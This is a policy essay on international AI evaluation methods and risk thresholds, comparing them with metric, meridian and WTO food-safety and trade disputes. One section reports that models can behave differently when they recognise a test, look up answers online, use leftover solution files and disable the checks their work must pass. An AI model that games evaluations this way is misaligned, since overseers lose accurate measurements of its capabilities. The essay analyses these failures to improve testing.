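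The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that three of the institutes have since published. France recommends starting from the decision a test is meant to inform and running cheap tests first. Singapore deals with complete systems and favours realistic test environments. Canada argues for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold details such as data on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Canada's exception is sensible, but it covers many of the tests that governments care most about. Other countries might see the method and the score for those tests, but not the questions.

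### What the guide asks of an evaluator

The Network wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the user. It covers automated tests, in which a computer program, often itself a language model, marks the answers. The guide assumes the evaluator will use an existing test instead of writing a new one.

An evaluator begins by writing down the purpose of the test and the exact ability it measures. "Cyber risk" would be too vague, because it could mean finding a flaw in a program, exploiting one, or moving through a computer network unnoticed. The Network wants a definition precise enough to limit what anyone can later claim from the score. The evaluator should also explain why the chosen tasks represent that ability and which parts of it they miss.

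The next step is to choose among existing tests. A good test has varied questions, enough of them to give statistically reliable results, and a suitable level of difficulty. So many frontier models now score near the top of older tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. A model may also have seen the questions during training. Keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk.

The evaluator then draws up a protocol that sets how to ask the questions, run the model and mark the answers. The Network says that marking should always follow the same criteria, so that a difference in scores reflects the answers and not the markers. But it allows the wording of the questions to vary between models when the purpose is to find out the most that each can do, because identical wording may suit one model and confuse another, which would make the comparison less fair.

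Capability elicitation means finding the most that a model can do. Evaluators try different instructions, allow more or less reasoning, and see what helps. They risk tuning the set-up to the questions they will use for the final score. The Network therefore suggests three separate sets: two to five questions for initial experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final measurement. It calls these proportions a rule of thumb.

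This precaution makes the score less certain. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the end. If the model answers 30 percent of those 50 correctly, with one attempt at each, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. With all 200 questions, it would be about 6. If a country required restrictions at 30 percent, either margin could leave it unclear whether a model had reached that threshold, but the wider one would do so for many more models.

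Evaluators must record the settings they used, including whether the safeguards were on. They should run several trials of each question, since a model can answer the same question differently even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. They should also say how they combined the results, for example by averaging them or by using pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds.

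The Network tells evaluators to pick the way of counting that suits the purpose and to document it, but does not specify which. The two testers in the imagined cyber test, who reported scores of 5 and 40 percent, could therefore both have followed the guide.

The remaining steps resemble good practice in any laboratory. The evaluator labels each version of the test code, starts with small runs to catch mistakes, and keeps full records of the model's inputs and outputs. Where a language model marks the answers, people should mark a representative sample to check its marking. Someone should also read the transcripts, especially the strange ones, because a model can fail by misunderstanding an instruction or succeed by finding the answers on the internet.

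### What the guide leaves out

The guide sets no safety thresholds, and no member has to use it. The Network also excluded guidance on how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a well-documented score but may not know whether it is alarming.

Several kinds of test are missing too:

| Excluded test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Agentic evaluation | Whether a model can complete a long task using software tools |
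| Human uplift study | Whether a model helps people do something better than an existing method, such as an internet search |
| Safeguard or "red-team" test | Whether an attacker can find weaknesses in the system |
| Propensity evaluation | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |

The Network also left out open-world evaluations, a newer approach whose methods are still emerging.

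These exclusions cover much of what worries governments. Testing whether a model can break into a network without help is an agentic evaluation, and testing whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon would normally take an uplift study. The participants in the November 2026 Paris call wanted tests to cover malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews. Loss of control depends partly on how a model tends to behave, which multiple-choice questions about its knowledge can't establish.

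So far the members have agreed only on the easier part of the subject, and they do not claim otherwise. They chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run those first, and many of the guide's practices also apply to agents. The AI Security Institute reported that the members, after presenting the guide at a meeting in Seoul, said they would turn to agentic capabilities next. Nobody yet knows whether their agreement would hold if they had to share a protocol for testing models' biological or cyber weapons capabilities, which would involve secret material.

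Leaving out thresholds probably also made it easier for governments to agree on the guide, because they could sign up to all of it without promising to restrict any model.

### The American draft behind it

Much of the guide is based on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which the Network cites at nearly every stage. NIST published it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, including developers. Its use is voluntary, and NIST wrote it partly from its experience of testing frontier models with American companies.

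Both texts begin with a section on setting objectives and choosing tests, followed by one on running them. NIST adds a third section, on analysing and reporting the results, which the Network's text lacks. The Network mentions margins of error and record-keeping in passing, and the February consensus includes some principles for reports, but NIST's draft gives fuller advice. It also covers agents, which the Network mostly leaves to that draft and other outside guides. The Network gives third-party evaluators more specific advice on capability elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation.

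This arrangement raises few sovereignty concerns for the United States, which has little reason to resist a foreign method based on its own. Other members have to consider what happens if the United States changes its approach. The guide refers to the initial draft of the NIST text, and NIST can revise that text without asking the Network.

Some of NIST's other work could lead organisations to test in more varied ways. In August 2026, NIST asked for comments on a framework that helps each organisation design its own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This is useful to a hospital or a bank with unusual needs, but less so to a government that wants to compare two frontier models on the same test.

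NIST has a route from guidance to formal standards. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one group in the consortium is preparing "zero drafts" on testing, which it will submit to the standards process led by private organisations. The plan fits the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi favour.

Britain is planning something similar. On 12 October 2026 its AI Security Institute announced a programme on best practice for frontier AI development, following a promise the prime minister made at the UN in September. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that existing practices have fallen behind the models' capabilities and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute hopes its work with developers could later inform formal technical standards, and says it does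 not want to impose requirements on them. It names its American counterpart as a partner.

So the two governments with the most active institutes both see voluntary practice as a step towards standards. But cooperating on methods doesn't guarantee access to models to test. In the same month, a British minister still had to reassure people that the institute could test the latest American models, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

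### Why an agreed method may still be a weak one

Even if every country adopted the guide, its scores might still be poor predictions of what a model does in use. A model may behave differently when something in the question suggests that it is being tested. The Network asks evaluators to report any sign of this, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers cannot yet measure that reliably. In the worst case, two laboratories could obtain the same reassuring score because the model recognised the test both times.

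Models also find shortcuts. They have looked up answers online, found solution files left in the test environment and disabled the checks that their work was supposed to pass. These shortcuts inflate a model's score, while safeguards can lower it by making the model refuse tasks it is able to do.

The next difficulty is reliability, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next try. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that their findings on the reliability of agents were directly relevant to the draft. A model that works half the time may be useless to an ordinary user but good enough for an attacker who can easily try again, so one average score is not enough to assess both usefulness and risk.

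Better statistics help somewhat. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST applied a statistical model called a generalised linear mixed model to the results of 22 frontier models on three common tests. In many cases it estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But this improves only the estimate of how well the models do on questions like those in the test, and can't show that those questions are a good guide to real harm.

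In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden data, so that developers cannot train on the questions. It begins with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Keeping the questions secret makes scores harder to inflate, but also harder for another country to check, because its experts cannot see what was asked. To accept the scores, a government that already distrusts Washington would have to rely more on American testers.

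Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, thinks the measurements are still very far from adequate. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she compares the present position to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. She wants to link the Network's institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more of the world has a say in what to measure. That would give countries like India a voice they now lack. It might also bring the Network closer to the UN institutions that the American government is trying to keep away from AI.

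These weaknesses matter to the argument over sovereignty because they give a reluctant government respectable reasons to reject a testing standard. ISO and IEC require technical comments with a negative vote, and a country that simply disliked outside rules could easily supply them. It could cite the model's awareness of the test, the small number of questions or the choice of ten attempts, and its objections might well be valid.

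### The metre and the meridian

Countries have agreed on units of measurement before without requiring people to use them at home. The United States was one of 17 states that signed the Metre Convention in 1875. In 1893 it defined its customary units from the metric standards, making a yard exactly 3600/3937 of a metre. Yet Congress never required Americans to use the metric system. It made metric units lawful in 1866 and encouraged voluntary conversion in 1975.

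An American builder who works in feet and inches is therefore using the metric system indirectly. A French engineer can convert the builder's figures and rely on the result. The United States kept its own units, and other countries could still understand its measurements.

France had a similar dispute over longitude and time. At a conference in Washington in October 1884, 22 countries voted to make the Greenwich meridian the world's prime meridian. San Domingo voted against, and France and Brazil abstained. The French delegates had argued for a neutral meridian that belonged to no great power. France held out until 1911, when it adopted Greenwich time without naming Greenwich in the law. The law defined legal time as Paris mean time less 9 minutes and 21 seconds.

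Governments sometimes accept a common practice more readily if they can describe it in their own way. The members of the Network took "safety" out of its name and went on testing models, and China has said that it respects the American term "super intelligence" but has not adopted it. These two cases suggest that countries can still measure frontier AI in a common way when some refuse to adopt common rules, or even common language.

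Agreements on units, such as the Metre Convention, are much less help with measuring the dangers of models. Agreeing on the length of a metre did not settle whether a bridge was safe, and nobody had to stop building because the United States had signed the convention. A score on a cyber test may lead directly to a decision to withhold a product, so governments and companies have a stronger motive to argue over how to measure it.

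France could also wait 27 years because the Earth did not change in the meantime and French navigators could convert from one meridian to the other by subtraction. But a test for frontier models may be out of date within months, and the models, unlike a length of cloth, can behave differently when measured.

Conversion is the hardest part to copy. In the imagined cyber test, a score of 5 percent from one attempt became 40 percent from ten because the model had the same 5 percent chance of breaking into each network on every attempt. If it instead always broke into 5 percent of the networks and never into the rest, it would score 5 percent however many attempts it had. A single-attempt score of 5 percent is therefore compatible with any ten-attempt score from 5 to about 40 percent, and another country could not tell which was right from the single-attempt score alone.

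Countries that want to keep their own scoring rules could still compare results if they shared the outcome of every attempt at every task. Given the outcomes of ten attempts, for example, each country could calculate the score by its own rule. The Network already asks evaluators to keep such records but does not require them to share the records with other governments.

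## Setting the level of acceptable risk

Two governments can have the same test results for a model and still disagree about what to do with it. Suppose the model breaks into a simulated network in three of every ten attempts. One government may think that makes it too dangerous to release, and the other may not. More testing won't resolve this, because they disagree about how much harm to accept in return for the technology's benefits.

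At the Paris summit in February 2025, AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts from AI companies, aviation and the nuclear industry about such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session, reduces the problem to "how safe is safe enough?" The participants acknowledged that any answer contains value judgements, which a precise number can hide. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but they cannot derive the limit itself from measurements.

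Governments also have more reason to defend their control over thresholds than over test methods, because a common threshold constrains their decisions more. American testers could count attempts in the same way as British testers and still approve any model they liked. A common threshold could oblige the US government to hold back an American company's best product because of a number that foreigners helped to choose.

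### Two undertakings from Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work together on guidelines for safety testing and to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals on the thresholds ready for the Paris summit. All ten members of the Network endorsed the statement.

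The Network's guide of July 2026 partly fulfilled the first undertaking. The second has produced no agreed thresholds. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. The September 2026 call for control of frontier models referred to capability thresholds but did not specify any.

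The ministers promised less than some of them claimed. Their text refers only to "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and quoted the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory.

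The ministers agreed that two capabilities could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Testers can use this list to decide what to look for, but it doesn't specify what level of either capability would be unacceptable.

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to take the first steps there towards standardised international thresholds, but the summit took a different direction. Vance told the audience, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States had insisted that the summit statement leave out existential risk, environmental impacts and the United Nations.

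Sovereignty is only part of the explanation. The American government had also changed since Seoul, and the science was immature. At the AISI and OECD session, participants pointed out that frontier models are new, have few past incidents to learn from and can do too many things for anyone to list every risk. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Immature science made it hard to agree on methods too, but governments still found a part of that subject on which they could make progress.

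*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that the signatories of the Seoul Declaration set the thresholds for acceptable risk. Their record counts against this proposal, because more than two years later they have agreed on testing practices but not on thresholds.

### Who sets thresholds now

The best-known numerical threshold in law is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

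Crossing this threshold doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. The threshold determines which models need close scrutiny, but does not specify what result in a dangerous-capability test would be unacceptable. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods.

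Regulators use training computation because they can determine it early. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that more computation has so far correlated with greater capabilities.

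The EU and the United States chose different thresholds even for this simple measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which capabilities are too dangerous. Under the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below them. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. A month earlier, *Frontier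 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) had reported that eight of the twenty signatories had published no policy, including the three Chinese companies it named, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

The published policies are hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what three leading American developers say about cyber attacks:

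| Company and level | What would cross the threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The model removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
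| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm would follow |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | None |

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, so Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum is feasible for that danger. But a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, since a capable model does not necessarily cause much additional harm. Outsiders often cannot check the companies' claims about whether a model has reached either level, because the companies rely on private tests.

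Chinese researchers have used a similar structure. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk management framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The framework is voluntary, so it does not bind the companies that failed to publish their own. But it suggests that Chinese and American experts could discuss thresholds without first explaining the idea to each other.

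*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the American company OpenAI proposed that it and its competitors accept common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Faisal describes them as principles for shared standards, and a regulator would still need to turn them into a measurable result.

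All this weakens the claim that each nation should set its own thresholds. Few nations have done so. If a government rejects a foreign threshold and sets none of its own, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the developer's managers are no more answerable to voters than a foreign committee is.

### The case for national thresholds

A government has a good democratic argument for setting its own threshold. A strict threshold may lead to job losses and delay useful products, while a loose one may expose people to attacks. Voters can remove a government that gets this balance wrong, but not the delegates to an international committee. The argument is weaker for the number of attempts in a test, which few voters would see as a political question.

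Countries also differ in how much harm the same model could do to them. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. They apply the formula to the whole world, but it works equally well for a single country.

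Suppose a model raises the success rate of attacks from 1 to 2 percent in every country. One country faces 10,000 attempts a year and loses $1 million from each success, so it can expect $100 million a year in additional harm. Another faces 1,000 attempts a year and loses $500,000 from each success, so it can expect an additional $5 million. If both were willing to accept $50 million a year, the first would restrict the model and the second would allow it. Each decision would be right by that country's own standards, even though both countries had the same test result and the same tolerance for harm.

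The inputs to this formula are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. The FBI's figure is too low for this purpose because it covers only what victims reported, but a government that wanted to play down the risk could cite it. Anterola and colleagues also describe the values in their cyber model, including attack volumes and success rates, as their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too thin to support any numerical minimum.

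Because the estimates depend so much on judgement, it matters who makes them. A government may reasonably suspect that foreign experts have chosen assumptions that suit their own countries' companies, and India already fears that the leading countries will set limits once they are safely ahead. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that a threshold's legitimacy depends partly on whether people see the process for setting it as independent and open to challenge. The participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from many separate models. They also noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates of risk.

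These are good reasons for a country to make the final decision on its own threshold, and for foreign experts to show how they reached theirs, but they do not justify refusing to state the national threshold.

### Harm that crosses borders

The main objection to purely national thresholds is that a country cannot choose its own level of risk if attackers can use a model that another country has released. In the example above, the second country allows the model because it expects only $5 million in harm. The first country may still suffer $100 million in harm, since a criminal can rent the model in the second country and attack a hospital in the first.

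The risk from a model depends partly on how the developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service. The factor is lower if the developer gives access only to trusted customers. It can be higher if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. One government's decision to allow publication therefore affects every other government, and nobody can reverse it.

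A strict national threshold may still delay attackers. In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models, which had trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on its cyber tasks in 2025, had since narrowed the gap. If that pattern holds, restricting the leading models would give defenders some months to prepare before attackers had comparable ones. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the sharp improvements of spring 2026.

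A frontier developer can't easily move to the country with the loosest rules, because it depends on enormous data centres and scarce staff. It can more easily release a product abroad first, or tell its government that it will lose to foreign competitors unless the government sets a higher threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe this kind of pressure between companies, where if one adopts weaker conditions, the others have a reason to follow. Governments proud of their national developers may well do the same.

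Their remedy is a common minimum, measured in a shared way, with each party free to be stricter. Applied to states, this would accommodate most of the arguments for national choice. A country with fragile hospitals could restrict models sooner than its neighbours, and its parliament could change its mind. But countries would give up the freedom to be more lenient than the minimum, which is the freedom most valuable to a government that hosts leading developers and thinks it is in a race.

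### What two British test results would mean

AISI's tests of network attacks show how a threshold would work with real scores. Its test range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

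Suppose state A restricts any model that succeeds in at least 20 percent of its attempts, while state B sets the threshold at 50 percent. The table gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval for each result, which is the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with it.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval | State A (20%) | State B (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% | Restricts | Allows |
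| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% | Restricts | Restricts |

The two states disagree only about the first result, so their different views of acceptable risk matter only for models that score between their thresholds. If models improve quickly, many will soon score above both, and the dispute will have been about a delay of a few weeks or months.

The intervals are wide enough that three successes in ten attempts are compatible with an underlying rate below state A's threshold or above state B's. Suppose the true rate is exactly 30 percent, so that A should restrict the model and B should allow it. If testers repeated the ten-attempt test many times, A would see fewer than two successes in about 15 percent of the tests and wrongly allow the model. B would see five or more in another 15 percent and wrongly restrict it.

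If the model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 21 to 40 percent, which lies between the two thresholds. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), 100 attempts could take up to 10 billion tokens for one model on one test. Either state could also account for the uncertainty in its rule. State B might restrict a model unless the whole interval lay below 50 percent, and it would then restrict a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

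The same uncertainty applies to the improvement between April and May. If both versions had the same underlying rate of about 45 percent, a difference at least as large as that between 3 and 6 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The score on "The Last Ones" alone would therefore not prove to a sceptical government that the newer version is more capable, though it probably is, because it also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range that no model had finished before.

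A different rule makes the method even more important. Suppose both states agree to restrict a model after any success at all, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

- with 1 attempt, 30 percent;
- with 5 attempts, 83 percent;
- with 10 attempts, 97 percent.

With the same threshold, the model escapes restriction 70 percent of the time under the first method and 3 percent under the last. A state that had lost the argument over the threshold could still get much of what it wanted by persuading a technical committee to allow only one attempt, and few people outside the committee would notice.

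The limit on computation offers another way to do this. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's ranges and found that they kept improving as testers allowed them more computation, with no sign of levelling off. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. That limit is sensible for tracking progress, but it would be lenient in a test for a legal threshold, because a well-funded attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens. The paper's finding also shows a weakness in the EU's presumption, since a model becomes more dangerous when its user can pay for longer attempts, even though its training computation has not changed.

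Other features of the range make it too easy. It has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI says it therefore cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A government that wanted to allow the model could fairly argue that 6 out of 10 overstates the danger.

Governments therefore cannot keep the method entirely separate from the threshold. They can agree on the number of attempts and the computing limit before anyone has seen a score, which makes it harder to choose these settings for their effect on a particular company. They can also report results at several computing limits, so that strict and lenient states can each find the figure their law requires. Finally, they need a rule on when a new version of a model must be retested, because State B would have approved the April version of Anthropic's model, but the May version would have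 exceeded its threshold.

### The right to be stricter about food

Governments have disagreed over acceptable risk in the food trade for decades. Since 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has handled these disputes under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers most other product rules.

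The SPS Agreement lets each member set the level of protection it considers appropriate, and notes that many members call this the "acceptable level of risk". But a member must base its measures on an assessment of the risks. It may not set arbitrarily different levels in comparable situations if this discriminates against other members or disguises a restriction on trade. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, a member may act provisionally, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

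The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two UN agencies, sets international standards, such as limits on drug residues in meat. A country that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the SPS Agreement. A country may set stricter ones, but it must justify them scientifically.

The dispute over beef hormones tested this compromise. In the 1980s the European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American farmers used widely, and it applied the ban to imports from 1989. In 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated five of the six disputed hormones as safe when used properly. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

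In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that Europe could choose a higher level of protection than Codex offered, and rejected the view that a national measure must conform to the international standard. Europe still lost because its risk assessment did not support the ban. Its studies dealt with the cancer risk from hormones in general, not specifically from residues in meat from treated cattle.

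The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States put 100 percent duties on products such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. In 2003 the EU adopted a new law that banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally, and claimed that it now complied. The United States and Canada disagreed, and a second round of litigation ended in 2008 without settling the question.

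In 2009 the two sides reached an agreement under which the EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle and the United States gradually lifted its retaliatory duties. A further agreement in 2019 reserved most of the quota for American producers. The ban on hormone-treated beef remained. In effect, the EU kept its risk threshold by first accepting lost exports and then letting in more of the beef it considered safe.

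The Codex vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was even closer. In July 2012 members adopted residue limits for the drug, including 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. European food safety experts had objected that the evidence on its effects on the human heart came from a study of only six men. The EU, China and Russia kept their bans after the vote.

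Codex adopted both standards despite the opposition, but some of the world's largest markets refused to apply them, which weakened them as common limits. The measurements were much more widely accepted than the limits, and trade continued between countries that never agreed on what was safe. Ten micrograms per kilogram is the same amount in Beijing as in Chicago, so an exporter who wanted to sell to China could raise pigs without the drug and have a laboratory test the meat.

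A frontier AI threshold that divided countries this sharply would be less likely to pass in SC 42 than in Codex. Codex could adopt the ractopamine limits with 51 percent of the vote, excluding abstentions, and the hormone standards with 53 percent, but both results are well short of the two-thirds majority that ISO and IEC require. SC 42 could more easily publish only a test method and let each government set its own threshold.

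This arrangement would protect people less well from the risks of AI than from those of food. A country that bans ractopamine can turn back treated meat at its ports, whatever its neighbours allow, but restricting a model that is good at hacking helps much less if criminals can use it from abroad. The SPS Agreement also puts pressure only on the stricter side. Europe had to defend its ban, but an exporting country does not have to justify a lenient rule at home, because importers can refuse the product.

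The duty to explain is easier to copy. Governments could keep their own AI thresholds but would have to publish the risk assessment behind each one, even a lenient one. A WTO-style panel would have trouble judging these assessments for now because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk against catastrophes that have not happened. The SPS rule on provisional measures suits that situation better. Under an AI version of the rule, a government that allowed an AI model on weak evidence would have to keep looking for better evidence, and reconsider its decision when a newer version had six successes where the earlier one had three.

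## Rival standards and the limits set by trade law

A government that dislikes an international testing standard can write its own and require every company selling in its market to meet it. If several large economies do this, a developer has to test the same model several times, and other countries may be unable to compare the results.

Trade law is the main legal restraint on this kind of resistance. The relevant treaty is the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. A different treaty, the SPS Agreement, governed the dispute over beef hormones.

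### What the TBT Agreement requires

Under the TBT Agreement, technical regulations are compulsory and standards are voluntary. Three of the agreement's provisions would matter if ISO and IEC published a method that set ten attempts per network for the imagined cyber test.

| Provision | Duty or benefit | Effect on the cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.4 | A member must base its technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective | A country that required models to pass a cyber test would have to start from the ten-attempt method |
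| Article 2.5 | Other members must presume that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows an international standard and serves a listed objective, such as safety or national security | A country that used the method would be hard to challenge, though a complainant could still rebut the presumption |
| Article 5.4 | A member must base its procedures for checking products on international guides and recommendations, unless they are inappropriate for it | A country's rules for running and certifying the test would also have to follow international guidance |

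Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* describes Article 2.4 as firmly establishing that members must use international standards, while Roberts and Ziosi stress its broad exceptions, which in practice allow national standards to diverge.

The duty also applies only to governments that issue technical regulations, so a country with no compulsory test can ignore an international method without breaking Article 2.4.

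### Sardines and the burden of proof

The leading case on Article 2.4, *EC–Sardines*, concerned which fish could be sold as sardines. In 1989 the European Community reserved the name "preserved sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish of the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peruvian exporters therefore could not use the word "sardines" in Europe for a related species, *Sardinops sagax*, although a Codex standard allowed them to call it "Pacific sardines" or "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained to the WTO in 2001.

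The panel that first heard the case ruled that Europe had to prove the Codex standard ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in September 2002, so Peru, as the complaining country, had to prove that the standard was both effective and appropriate for Europe's aims of consumer protection, market transparency and fair competition. A standard is effective if it achieves the aims and appropriate if it suits them.

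Peru still won, because Europe's defence depended on its consumers understanding "sardines" to mean only the European species, and the evidence did not support this. In 2003 the EU changed its law so that Peruvian exporters could use the word if they added the scientific name.

Europe also argued that the Codex standard did not count because Codex might not have adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body rejected this argument, since the TBT Agreement also covers standards adopted without consensus. An AI testing standard that passed in SC 42 over the objections of several governments could therefore serve as the starting point for those governments' own regulations.

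But a complainant would find it much harder to prove its case about a cyber test than about a standard for fish. A government that rejected the ISO method could point to the known weaknesses of such tests, and the complaining country would have to show that the method worked despite them. While the science is immature, this burden of proof favours the government that rejects the method.

### Tuna and the meaning of "international"

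Governments can rely on Article 2.4 only if the standard is international. *US–Tuna II*, a dispute about the "dolphin-safe" label, depended partly on what makes a standard international.

The United States set its own conditions for using the "dolphin-safe" label on tuna. Mexico complained in 2008 that the American government should have used the definition from a regional agreement on dolphin conservation to which both countries belonged. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this definition was not an international standard. Such a standard has to come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. The Appellate Body did not accept that the invitation was a formality.

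It also took account of principles that WTO members had agreed in 2000. Under these principles, a body that writes international standards should work transparently, be open at every stage of drafting, act impartially and by consensus, and help developing countries take part.

ISO and IEC would probably pass this test, since any country can join through its national standards body. The Network would probably fail, because there is no sign that every WTO member has a right to join its ten existing members. Its guide to good testing practice may be better than anything SC 42 has published, but a government could disregard it without having to explain why under Article 2.4. An American standard would fail more clearly, even if many allies used it, unless the United States took it to an open body for approval.

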